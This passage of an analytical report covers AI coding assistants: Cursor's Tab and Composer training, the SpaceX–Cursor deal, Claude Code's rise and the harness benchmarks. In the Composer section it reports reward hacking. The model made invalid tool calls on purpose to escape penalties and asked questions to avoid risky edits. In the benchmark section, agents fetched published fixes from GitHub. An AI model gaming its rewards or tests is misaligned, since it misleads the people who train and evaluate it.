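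The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the improvement was mostly that developers were interrupted less. Cursor did not publish the starting rate, but if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. This is a real gain, because a model that had only become more cautious would also have withheld some suggestions that developers wanted. But it is modest for one of the largest collections of such data, and it comes from Cursor's own comparison.

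The method is also easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version built on Continue, a free coding plug-in. The plug-in records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning and frequent updates for its next-edit model. A rival still needs users to generate this data, but Microsoft has plenty of users.

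### Composer and its outside base model

Completion was becoming a smaller part of the market, so Cursor also needed a good model for agents. It launched Composer in October 2025 and released a second version in March 2026. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had published. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano describes starting from an existing model as a way to get a useful model to users quickly and then specialise it around how they work.

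Cursor trained Kimi further in two stages. It first continued the ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict text, on a large collection of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on a mix of programming tasks that reflected the product's most common uses. For each task, the system ran a group of attempts and scored them on the quality of the solution. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

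These sessions were simulated. Each attempt ran in its own virtual computer, with a copy of Cursor's harness and the tools that the finished model would have. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits that users would find annoying, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalized long answers. This penalty rose fastest at the start of an answer, so that the model would be quick on easy requests but could still take its time on hard ones.

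Composer 2 improved greatly on its base model in Cursor's own test, CursorBench, but the public tests give a more mixed result.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench's tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Its requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public tests, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in those tests. This makes it more realistic, but Cursor wrote the test and trained a model for the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, in which models repair faults in public projects, Composer 2 beats Kimi by 8.6 points when both use Cursor's harness, but it beats the score Moonshot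 reports for Kimi by only 0.7 points. Much of what Composer learned for that test therefore seems to be how to work well inside Cursor. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Composer 2 beats even Moonshot's reported score for Kimi by 10.9 points, so the training clearly did more than fit the model to one product.

Cursor adds live usage data separately. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company extended the Tab method to its agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It counts it as a good sign if the shop's developer keeps the agent's repair, and as a bad sign if the developer complains that customers still pay twice. Cursor then adjusts the model, checks it against CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing has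 become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

Live data is useful because a simulation can imitate a computer much better than it can imitate the person using it. But a model can exploit flaws in rewards based on live data. At first Cursor discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor had to find both problems and change the reward, so a rival with the same data but less experience might get less from it.

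In controlled comparisons on Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These changes are small beside the 17-point rise on CursorBench between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, although the measures differ and small gains can add up over many five-hour cycles. Even so, most of the visible progress seems to have come from the expensive simulated training, which uses usage data to help choose the tasks but relies mainly on computing power.

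### Why more data helps less and less

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model when customer data protect a leader in competition between firms whose products improve as people use them. They distinguish learning across users, in which a firm pools many customers' data to improve the product for everyone, from learning within one user, in which the product improves for a customer through that customer's own use.

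Learning from all users' data favours the firm with the most customers, but it does not tie any of them to the product. A developer who leaves Cursor loses no personalisation and immediately benefits from what the new product has learned from its own users. Learning from an individual user's data to improve the product for that user makes switching harder, because a rival's product has to start again with that customer.

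Tab and Composer learn almost entirely from data pooled across users. Learning specific to each organisation would give customers a reason to stay, but it was still a plan in March, when Jackson and colleagues wrote in their post that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A team's guidance files also adapt Cursor to its project, but the team can take them to another tool.

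The advantage also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. If a model's errors fall in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1, ten times as much data would cut errors by about 21%. An assistant that fails on 20 tasks in 100 would fail on about 16 with ten times the data and 12.6 with a hundred times. Halving its errors would take 1,024 times as much. A rival with half the leader's data would make only about 7% more errors, or 21.4 failures instead of 20, a difference few developers would notice.

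The exponent is only an illustration, and nobody outside Cursor knows the real one, but it has a basis in published research. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls with more training text, with an exponent of about 0.095. Feedback from users may be worth more per record than ordinary text, but it would have to be worth far more to change the overall conclusion.

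Cursor's data also lose value quickly, because its live training needs responses to the current model. Records from the last few hours therefore matter most, though older ones can still show which tasks are common or serve as ordinary training text. Having had the most users last year gives a company little advantage in live training over the company with the most users today, which by mid-2026 was Anthropic.

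Customers' privacy settings further reduce the data Cursor can train on. Cursor does not train on a customer's code when privacy mode is on, and the setting is on by default for teams. The companies that provide most of its revenue are therefore likely to provide the least data. As a result, Cursor probably has little training data from large private code bases, where a specialised assistant would be most valuable. Rivals that sell to the same companies usually face similar limits, which makes it harder for anyone to build a lead from this data.

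Claude Code's rise is the clearest evidence that usage data did not protect Cursor. Cursor had been collecting this data for nearly two years when Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code, which matched Cursor in JetBrains' survey within another year. Anthropic had other sources of data, including its chat product, but no comparable history of how programmers respond inside an editor.

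### Grok 4.5 as a test

SpaceX's work with Cursor tested the value of Cursor's usage data in a different way. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI laboratory, xAI (now SpaceXAI), in February 2026. The laboratory had enormous computing capacity but no leading coding model. In April it began a partnership with Cursor, and on 8 July the two released Grok 4.5, the first Grok model they had trained together. If usage data were what xAI had lacked, the new model should have been much better at programming.

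Grok 4.5 seems to have been a large step forward. The Information reported that Musk called it "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but much faster, and noted that SpaceX was late to this market. GitHub had been selling access to Opus 4.7 since at least April, so by Musk's own comparison Grok was some months behind, but it was cheap. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) gives a price of $6 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for the most powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. According to tbreak, that put it level with the top setting of GPT-5.6.

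SpaceX therefore went from a weak position to near the front in less than four months, which is very fast for a large company. But usage data were only one of several things the partnership changed at once.

Computing power was certainly necessary. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. But it cannot have been enough, because xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025, by Granda's account, and was still behind.

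Staff are harder to rule out. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders, had moved to xAI in February and reported directly to Musk, according to The American Bazaar. The partnership then gave SpaceX help from a team that had built three versions of Composer in six months. That team knew how to build realistic training tasks, which rewards went wrong, and how to fit a model to a harness. Its members learned this partly from watching users, but a rival could gain the same knowledge by hiring them.

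Composer 2.5, which Cursor released after the partnership began and before Grok 4.5, offers a partial comparison. Cursor reportedly planned to train it on xAI's chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but again started from Kimi K2.5. The result rivalled Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor's team therefore reached roughly the same level from two different starting models, which suggests that Cursor contributed something important in both cases. The comparison cannot separate the effects of Cursor's data and its staff, because both were present each time.

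A proper test would train the same model twice with the same people and chips, once with Cursor's usage data and once without. The closest published equivalent is the controlled comparisons on Composer 1.5, where the quality measures improved by two or three per cent. We guess that the data made a useful contribution to Grok 4.5, but that the training team and the chips together explain more of the improvement.

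### From an option to a purchase

SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor before it knew how well the partnership would work. Anysphere granted SpaceX an exclusive option on 19 April 2026, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator. The companies signed an agreement on computing power the same day, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, but did not publish its terms. Two days later SpaceX announced that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work.

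Walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion including service fees, according to Tully. Fortune (2026) reported a termination fee of $1.5 billion, so most of that total was apparently for services. SpaceX used its option before Grok 4.5 came out, and the companies signed a merger agreement on 16 June. Granda had expected SpaceX to complete the purchase only if Cursor trained a leading coding model. Some shareholders who worked for Anysphere signed agreements of a kind that buyers commonly use to keep important employees, which suggests that SpaceX valued the staff highly.

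The sale closed on 14 August, and Anysphere's owners received SpaceX shares rather than cash. Cursor said in its announcement that the main benefit was computing power. It said access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, a name it already used for its own terminal agent. It kept Cursor's harness. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) attributes the product's popularity to that harness, which now also runs the terminal agent, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX had its own model and terminal program but replaced the software connecting them with Cursor's, which is some evidence that a good harness is harder to build than its simple loop suggests.

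SpaceX also rewrote the interface developers use to manage their agents, and the new one is reportedly three times as responsive. Coding agents did much of the work, according to the title of Smith (2026), *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. The release came fifteen weeks after the sale closed. Cursor's early advantage came largely from its interface, and if agents can now rebuild an interface in weeks, competitors can use them to imitate it. Competitors still need time to learn which interface developers want, but they can study products already on sale.

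### Was the lead worth $60 billion?

Granda says SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, usage data and distribution. SpaceX spoke of Cursor's "product and distribution to expert software engineers". More than a million people used Cursor every day, and SpaceX could not have gained that many programmers quickly with a new product and a weak reputation in coding. The price does not by itself prove that Cursor had built something lasting.

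Cursor was not desperate for money either. Fortune reported that it had $2.7 billion in cash and about $550 million in liabilities at the end of its financial year. It was also reportedly raising another $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. That planned investment is better evidence of Cursor's value than SpaceX's offer, because the investors would have paid in cash and, unlike SpaceX, were not trying to rescue an AI laboratory.

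The $60 billion price is a less reliable guide to Cursor's value because SpaceX paid with shares that may have been expensive. Before SpaceX went public, Granda noted that its rumoured valuation of $2 trillion was 125 times its 2025 revenue. A company valued that highly can pay 30 times revenue for another firm and give up only a small part of its equity. Tully estimated that the purchase would dilute existing shareholders by about 3.5%. The price also included whatever Cursor was worth as a remedy for SpaceX's weakness, which no other buyer would have valued in the same way.

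The main reason to think Cursor could not have stayed ahead alone is that it depended on other companies' models. It was paying competitors for many of the models it offered, and the cheaper models it trained itself started from Moonshot's. Its cash reserve of $2.7 billion was large for a software company but small for a laboratory training leading models from scratch. It would have covered about a fifth of what xAI spent on chips and data centres in 2025. Cursor would also have had less reason to give up its independence for computing power if it had expected its interface, its users and their data to keep it ahead.

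Cursor's loss of users in 2026 is weaker evidence, because JetBrains measured it after SpaceX had announced its option to buy Cursor, and some developers may have left because of the deal. But Claude Code had caught up with Cursor before there was any deal.

On balance, Cursor's lead was valuable but not durable. In about three years the start-up built a product that a much larger company chose to buy rather than imitate, and early investors did extremely well. But the lead was worth most to an owner with its own chips and a model to put into the product, and Cursor had secured neither on its own.

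SpaceX's ownership could also limit the choice of models, which is one of the reasons for choosing Cursor. Granda called Cursor's freedom to use any model its strongest moat and warned that SpaceX might push customers towards Grok. The renamed product still offers models from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI has postponed its planned withdrawal without setting a new date. Cursor has gained a supplier that will not cut it off, but it now depends on SpaceX's competitors for much of the choice that attracted its users.

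## Claude Code: from a prototype to the most used assistant

Anthropic supplied many of the models used in Cursor, then overtook it with an assistant that began as one engineer's experiment. Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, according to Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025), and began trying out uses for its model, Claude, through the same interface that customers pay for. In *Claude Code*, a Latent Space podcast interview from around spring 2025, Cherny recalled that one experiment ran in a terminal and commented on the music he was playing. The experimental tool became useful once he let it run commands and write code.

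Cherny gave the tool to a core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. Daily use rose so fast that the company decided to release it. The original team was Cherny, Sid Bidasaria and one other engineer. Cat Wu, who had been sending Cherny feedback as a user, became the product manager. By the time of the interview, at least one more engineer was working on permissions.

| Date | Stage |
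|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cherny joins Anthropic and starts experimenting |
| Late 2024 | Anthropic's own staff adopt the prototype |
| February 2025 | Public preview |
| May 2025 | General release |
| Late 2025 | Run rate of $1 billion |
| January 2026 | 18% of developers use it at work, level with Cursor |
| February 2026 | Run rate of $2.5 billion |
| May–July 2026 | 39% use it at work, first place in JetBrains' survey |

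A handful of people therefore took about five months to get from prototype to preview. The team's size is a poor guide to the cost, because the product depended on a model that was far more expensive to build. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A company without such a model could have hired equally good engineers and still ended up with a much weaker product.

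### What the model receives at each step

Claude Code runs the usual agent loop. The model keeps no state between calls, so the harness has to send all the necessary context each time.

Suppose the online shop's developer asks Claude Code to fix the double charge. The harness starts with a preamble of general instructions and a description of each tool the model may use. It adds the project's guidance file, CLAUDE.md, and then the developer's request. The model replies with a request to search for "payment". Searching and reading need no approval, so the harness runs the search, adds the result to the history, and sends the preamble and the whole history back to the model.

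Before making the model's edit to the payment file, the harness prompts the developer for approval, unless the developer has approved such edits in advance. It then makes the edit and continues in the same way through the tests. If the history becomes too long for the model to process at once, the harness has Claude summarise it and continues from the summary, a process Anthropic calls compaction.

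Sending the history again at every step makes long tasks expensive. If the preamble has P tokens, each step adds h tokens to the history, and the task takes n steps, the model reads in total about

nP + h × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it matters more than the preamble on long tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured a preamble of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness whose one tool is the command line. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on difficult repairs and Claude Code took 104. If each step added 1,000 tokens in both, Claude Code would send about 7.1 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent about 10 million. The 1,000 figure is illustrative, but Liu and Han did find that the lightest harness used the most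 tokens with that model. Suppliers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces but does not eliminate the cost of repetition.

Anthropic kept the harness fairly simple. For compaction, the team tried cutting old messages and rewriting old tool results before settling on asking the model for a summary. It also considered elaborate designs for long-term memory but chose a text file. Cherny told Latent Space that a feature can go into the model, the harness, or a wider workflow that calls Claude Code. Anthropic can use all three, whereas a company that relies on another company's model can't build features into the model.

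### Why Anthropic chose a terminal

Claude Code ran in the terminal, so Anthropic did not have to build an editor. Cherny said that if the team had wanted a product with immediate broad appeal, it would have built something like Cursor or Windsurf. Instead, it designed for what models would be able to do some months later. If Anthropic had built an editor, it would have spent its effort where Cursor was strongest, and the interface for checking each line would have become less important as the model took on longer tasks.

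Besides working alongside any editor, a terminal program lets other programs start it. Anthropic used this to check its own code automatically. Claude looked for problems such as comments that no longer matched the code, fixed them and saved the changes. Customers ran Claude Code over large test suites to find outdated tests. Uses like these connect the product to a team's workflow, though another agent with a similar command could take over many of them.

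Claude Code had some drawbacks. Terminals display text differently, and Cherny compared supporting them all to building websites for the incompatible browsers of the past. Claude Code was also expensive. Early users spent an average of about $6 on each day they used it, or roughly $126 over a month of 21 working days, while Cursor cost $20 a month. Cherny answered that engineers cost far more, so a large gain in their output would easily pay for the tool.

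### Explanations for its rise

A better model is the most obvious explanation. Claude Code wrote perhaps 10–20% of Cherny's code at first, and the share rose as Anthropic released stronger models, according to a post by WorkOS, a company that sells sign-on software. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny and Wu estimated that Claude had written about 80% of Claude Code itself. By June 2026, Cherny had written no code by hand for eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). Cherny is not a typical user, and the harness was changing over the same period, but the pattern is what we would expect if better models were the main cause.

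Cursor and Copilot also sold access to Claude, so a superior model can't by itself explain why someone who already had Claude in Cursor would move to Claude Code.

Price may be part of the reason for Claude Code's growth. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. A rival that buys Claude at the published rate pays the full dollar, so Anthropic can afford to give its own subscribers much more use for the same fee. But the growth rates Kahn reports imply that serving customers cost nearly 90 cents per dollar of sales a year earlier, when Claude Code was new. Low costs therefore explain the growth of 2026 better than the early adoption. These figures are averages across all of Anthropic's products and exclude the cost of developing models.

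Anthropic can also fit the model and the harness to each other. If this helps much, the same Claude model should do clearly better in Claude Code than in other harnesses.

Anthropic's staff also used the product every day for free, and some used thousands of dollars' worth in a day, so they could learn what heavy use was like before most customers could afford it. A more unusual advantage was that the people training the model were among the users. Daily use alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because engineers at Cursor and GitHub use their own products too.

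Timing helped, since Claude Code reached the terminal before Codex and Copilot. But Aider had already shown that developers would use an assistant in a terminal, and Cursor and Devin had released agents before Anthropic did, so being early was not enough for any of them. Claude Code seems to have come out when a model had just become good enough to work with little supervision, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of model quality.

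A large company could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning its developers to Claude Code, Cursor or OpenCode, all with the same Claude model and the same price to the user, and letting them choose freely after a month. If developers generally moved to Claude Code, that would suggest an advantage from its harness or its fit with Claude. Repeating the test with another laboratory's model in all three products would distinguish between the two, because an advantage from joint training should mostly disappear. Timing could be tested by comparing firms that first approved agents in early 2025 with firms that did so a year later, when there were more good alternatives. If an early start itself mattered, the first group should still use Claude Code more.

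### The leak of March 2026

Nobody has published such an experiment, but an accident provides a rough test of one part of the product. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, and other people rewrote it within hours. If the harness was Anthropic's main advantage and secrecy protected it, the leak gave competitors the most valuable thing they lacked.

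The code showed how Claude Code runs its loop, what instructions it gives the model, how it defines tools and permissions, and how it manages a long history. It did not include Claude's weights, Anthropic's training data and methods, the company's computing capacity, or customers' records.

The leak also revealed less than its size suggests, because Claude Code runs on the customer's computer. In spring 2025, Latent Space's hosts mentioned that someone had already published a reconstruction of the code, though the reconstruction had since disappeared from the web. Anyone who records the traffic between the program and the model can also read the preamble.

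Claude Code kept growing after the leak. Its share in JetBrains' surveys more than doubled between January and mid-2026, although nearly three months of that period came before the leak. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company's revenue in the quarter that began the day after the leak was 144% higher than in the previous quarter. That figure covers the whole company, but such fast growth makes a large loss of coding customers unlikely.

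This is reasonable evidence that Claude Code's lead did not depend on keeping its code secret. It is much weaker evidence about the value of the harness, because we cannot observe how the market would have developed without the leak. In a fast-growing market, a product can lose some customers to imitators and still gain many more. Codex also grew quickly over these months, and we cannot tell from the totals whether ideas from the leaked code helped it or any other rival.

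The rewritten versions were poor substitutes. A business that cares about legal risk is unlikely to build on code that its owner never meant to release. A copy also starts to fall behind immediately, since popular harnesses receive more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. People who wanted to use a copy with Claude still had to buy access from Anthropic, which restricts the use of its subscriptions in other companies' tools.

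A harness can also be essential without being scarce. Developers could already get OpenCode and other capable harnesses for free, so one more public harness would change little even if every user depended heavily on having a good one.

### One model in several harnesses

Controlled tests give a better idea of how much the harness contributes. Liu and Han (October 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects, each with tests that check the fix. They cut the agents off from the internet because, in early runs, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

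Earlier comparisons usually ran each combination once. Models don't give the same answer every time, so a difference between two harnesses may be due to chance. Liu and Han therefore also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much the results varied. The table gives some of their scores, with repeated runs listed separately.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
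| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest tasks (number solved) | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 other tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks (number solved) | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 other tasks | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |

With Anthropic's own model, Claude Code had no advantage on the hardest tasks and led by about two points on the others. That lead was not statistically significant once Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons, and their intervals for it ran from roughly zero to four points. Across all the models, changing the harness altered the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model altered it on 26%.

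A harness can still make a difference with a particular model. OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A company that controls both the model and the harness can find and fix such problems, so developing them together may help mainly by preventing occasional bad combinations.

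Changes to Claude Code itself seem to have added little to these scores. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code released a year earlier, and it came within one task of its results in the current version. With only 45 tasks, this rules out a very large improvement but not a moderate one. A test that small would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree. *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks. The best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models never changed. The average scores are more relevant to joint training. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own maker's harness, but it also rose by 0.046 in OpenCode, which was not designed for Kimi. GPT-5.5 gained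 0.019 in its maker's harness and 0.014 in OpenCode. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving Claude Code, and little came from a special fit between a model and its maker's harness.

In *TxBench-PP* (June 2026), a study of drug-research tasks, Claude Code scored 4.4 points lower than Pi, a simpler harness with only three tools, when both used the same Claude Opus models. Upgrading Pi from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 raised its score by only slightly more than that. The tasks were not ordinary programming, but the result would be hard to explain if training Claude alongside Claude Code gave the product a large general advantage.

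The harness probably mattered more when Cherny began. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on agents, collected scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, and scores for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 that ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The test conditions were not all equal, and the second range mixes two models, but the drop from a 20-point spread to about four points is large enough to suggest that stronger models need less help from the harness. A good harness may therefore have given Claude Code a useful start in 2025, even though it makes little difference to what the newest models can solve.

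The effect on cost can be much larger. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of zero to eight points in the share of tasks solved, but up to 40-fold differences in tokens used per success. Liu and Han found a smaller range, and with Opus 5.5 the three harnesses cost almost the same on the hardest tasks.

These tests all leave out much of what a developer notices, such as how easy it is to follow the agent's work, interrupt it or trust its permission system. SWE-bench Verified is also public and fairly old, so models may have memorized some of the repairs, which would hide differences between harnesses. There is good evidence that the harness adds little to the range of problems a strong model can solve, but it may well affect which product people enjoy using.

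### Revenue and heavy users

Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion about six months after its general release, while Cursor took more than two and a half years. By February 2026 Claude Code was ahead of Cursor, at $2.5 billion. Anthropic also earns money when people use Claude inside Cursor or Copilot, so Claude Code's figures understate Anthropic's income from coding.

Later sources cover Anthropic as a whole. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. Sacra's summary of the amended filing puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

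Most of this money comes from about 11,900 large customers, each of which had brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in the remaining 26%, or around $230 each.

Within the first group, nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Dependence on single customers has fallen a little. McEachran (2026) notes in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that two unnamed customers accounted for 12% each in 2025, while none exceeded 10%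 in the first nine months of 2026.

Coding is probably a large part of the heaviest spending. Users of Anthropic's enterprise plan who do not write code average less than $75 a month, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Even early users of Claude Code spent more than that. An agent can also run up a large bill while no one is watching. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story deserves some caution because it is second-hand and a bill of that size would put the client among Anthropic's largest customers.

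The same spending makes Anthropic vulnerable. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based charges, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power for years ahead, much of it even if customers don't need it. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it may have to lower its prices and says it expects growth to slow.

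Anthropic's sales partners are another risk. Almost half of its revenue comes through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing products. They give Anthropic access to customers who already have contracts with them, but they could also steer those customers elsewhere. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of its own models, so it does not seem to regard its current lead as secure.

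### Why 900% retention is weak evidence of lock-in

Anthropic's net revenue retention, which the amended filing put at about 900%, seems to point the other way. This measure divides what a company's customers from a year ago spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. At about 900%, the old customers as a group are spending about nine times as much as they did a year ago.

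Suppose 100 companies each spent $100,000 a year ago, for a total of $10 million. Forty of them then left, and the other 60 now spend $1.5 million each, for a total of $90 million. The retention rate is 900%, even though 40% of the customers left. In an ordinary market, a high rate would imply that few customers had left, because the remaining ones could never spend enough to make up for such losses. But a high rate is very weak evidence of that when companies are moving much of their programming to agents within a year or two.

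Retention can also be high while a supplier's share of each customer's spending falls. A company that spent $100,000 on Claude and nothing on its rivals might now spend $900,000 on Claude and the same amount on OpenAI's models. Anthropic would again record 900%, although its share of that company's spending had fallen from 100% to 50%. According to Sacra, many companies use both and shift work between them as new models come out.

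PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code at 54% of large companies' spending on coding. It argues that the tool is so deeply embedded in these companies' automatic testing, release systems and compliance rules that they would not leave it for a better model. Such lock-in is plausible for a bank that has built its checks around one agent, but retention figures cannot confirm it.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that most customers are not yet bound to stay. Kahn describes an effort to move large customers to multi-year agreements, with minimum payments in return for lower prices. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. If the product itself made leaving difficult, the company would have less need to offer discounts for staying.

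Better evidence would be the share of customers who stay, not counting growth in their spending, and Anthropic's share of each customer's AI spending. These figures would be most useful for a period when a competitor had an equally good model, and the third quarter of 2026 comes close. Growth fell from 144% to 47%, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported a return to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models having become less impressive relative to OpenAI's, though he expects growth to recover and also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

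Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown in growth. Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would still have been only about 52%. But revenue rose by $5.4 billion in three months, so customers did not leave en masse. They seem willing to send new work elsewhere when another model looks better, while leaving much of their existing work with Claude. They may have left it there because of switching costs, because they were satisfied with the product, or because only a few months had passed.

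## OpenAI Codex: a late entrant that gained users fast

OpenAI's Codex is the most obvious alternative for customers who want to move work away from Claude Code. When OpenAI entered this market, it already had a leading model, plenty of money and the world's best-known AI product, ChatGPT. Yet very few developers used Codex during its first nine months.

OpenAI has given the name to several products.

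| Date | Product |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex, the model behind the first Copilot |
| April 2025 | Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal |
| May 2025 | A cloud version, which works on OpenAI's servers and can open pull requests |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for this agent |
| February 2026 | A desktop app for managing several agents at once |
| July 2026 | The app becomes part of ChatGPT's desktop program |

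The 2021 model has little in common with the later products except its name.

### Fast to release, slow to catch on

OpenAI released Codex CLI very quickly, two months after Claude Code's preview. But the first version was limited in scope, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academics the company paid. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, says Codex had poor Windows support and basic functions far worse than Claude Code's, and that OpenAI treated it as a research project with far fewer resources than ChatGPT.

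Codex took most of a year to perform about as well as Claude Code. The same article dates this to February 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on a general index of model ability and beat it by more than 10% on core programming tests. OpenAI reports that Codex already accounted for most of its average engineer's use of the company's products by December 2025. These engineers had unlimited access and good reason to like the product, so the delay suggests that Codex wasn't good enough for much of their work until late 2025.

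Codex still trails Claude Code in use. Its share in the JetBrains surveys rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by mid-year, less than half of Claude Code's. But the second survey ended in July, so it missed most of a surge in Codex use that began that month.

OpenAI does not publish its costs, so we can't tell whether Codex makes a profit or how long it took to make one. OpenAI's total revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, and its sales to businesses doubled, according to 财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Codex may have contributed a good deal to that growth, but the totals also include ChatGPT subscriptions and sales of models to other companies.

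### What OpenAI's user figures count

OpenAI has announced user numbers often, but it changed what they count halfway through 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
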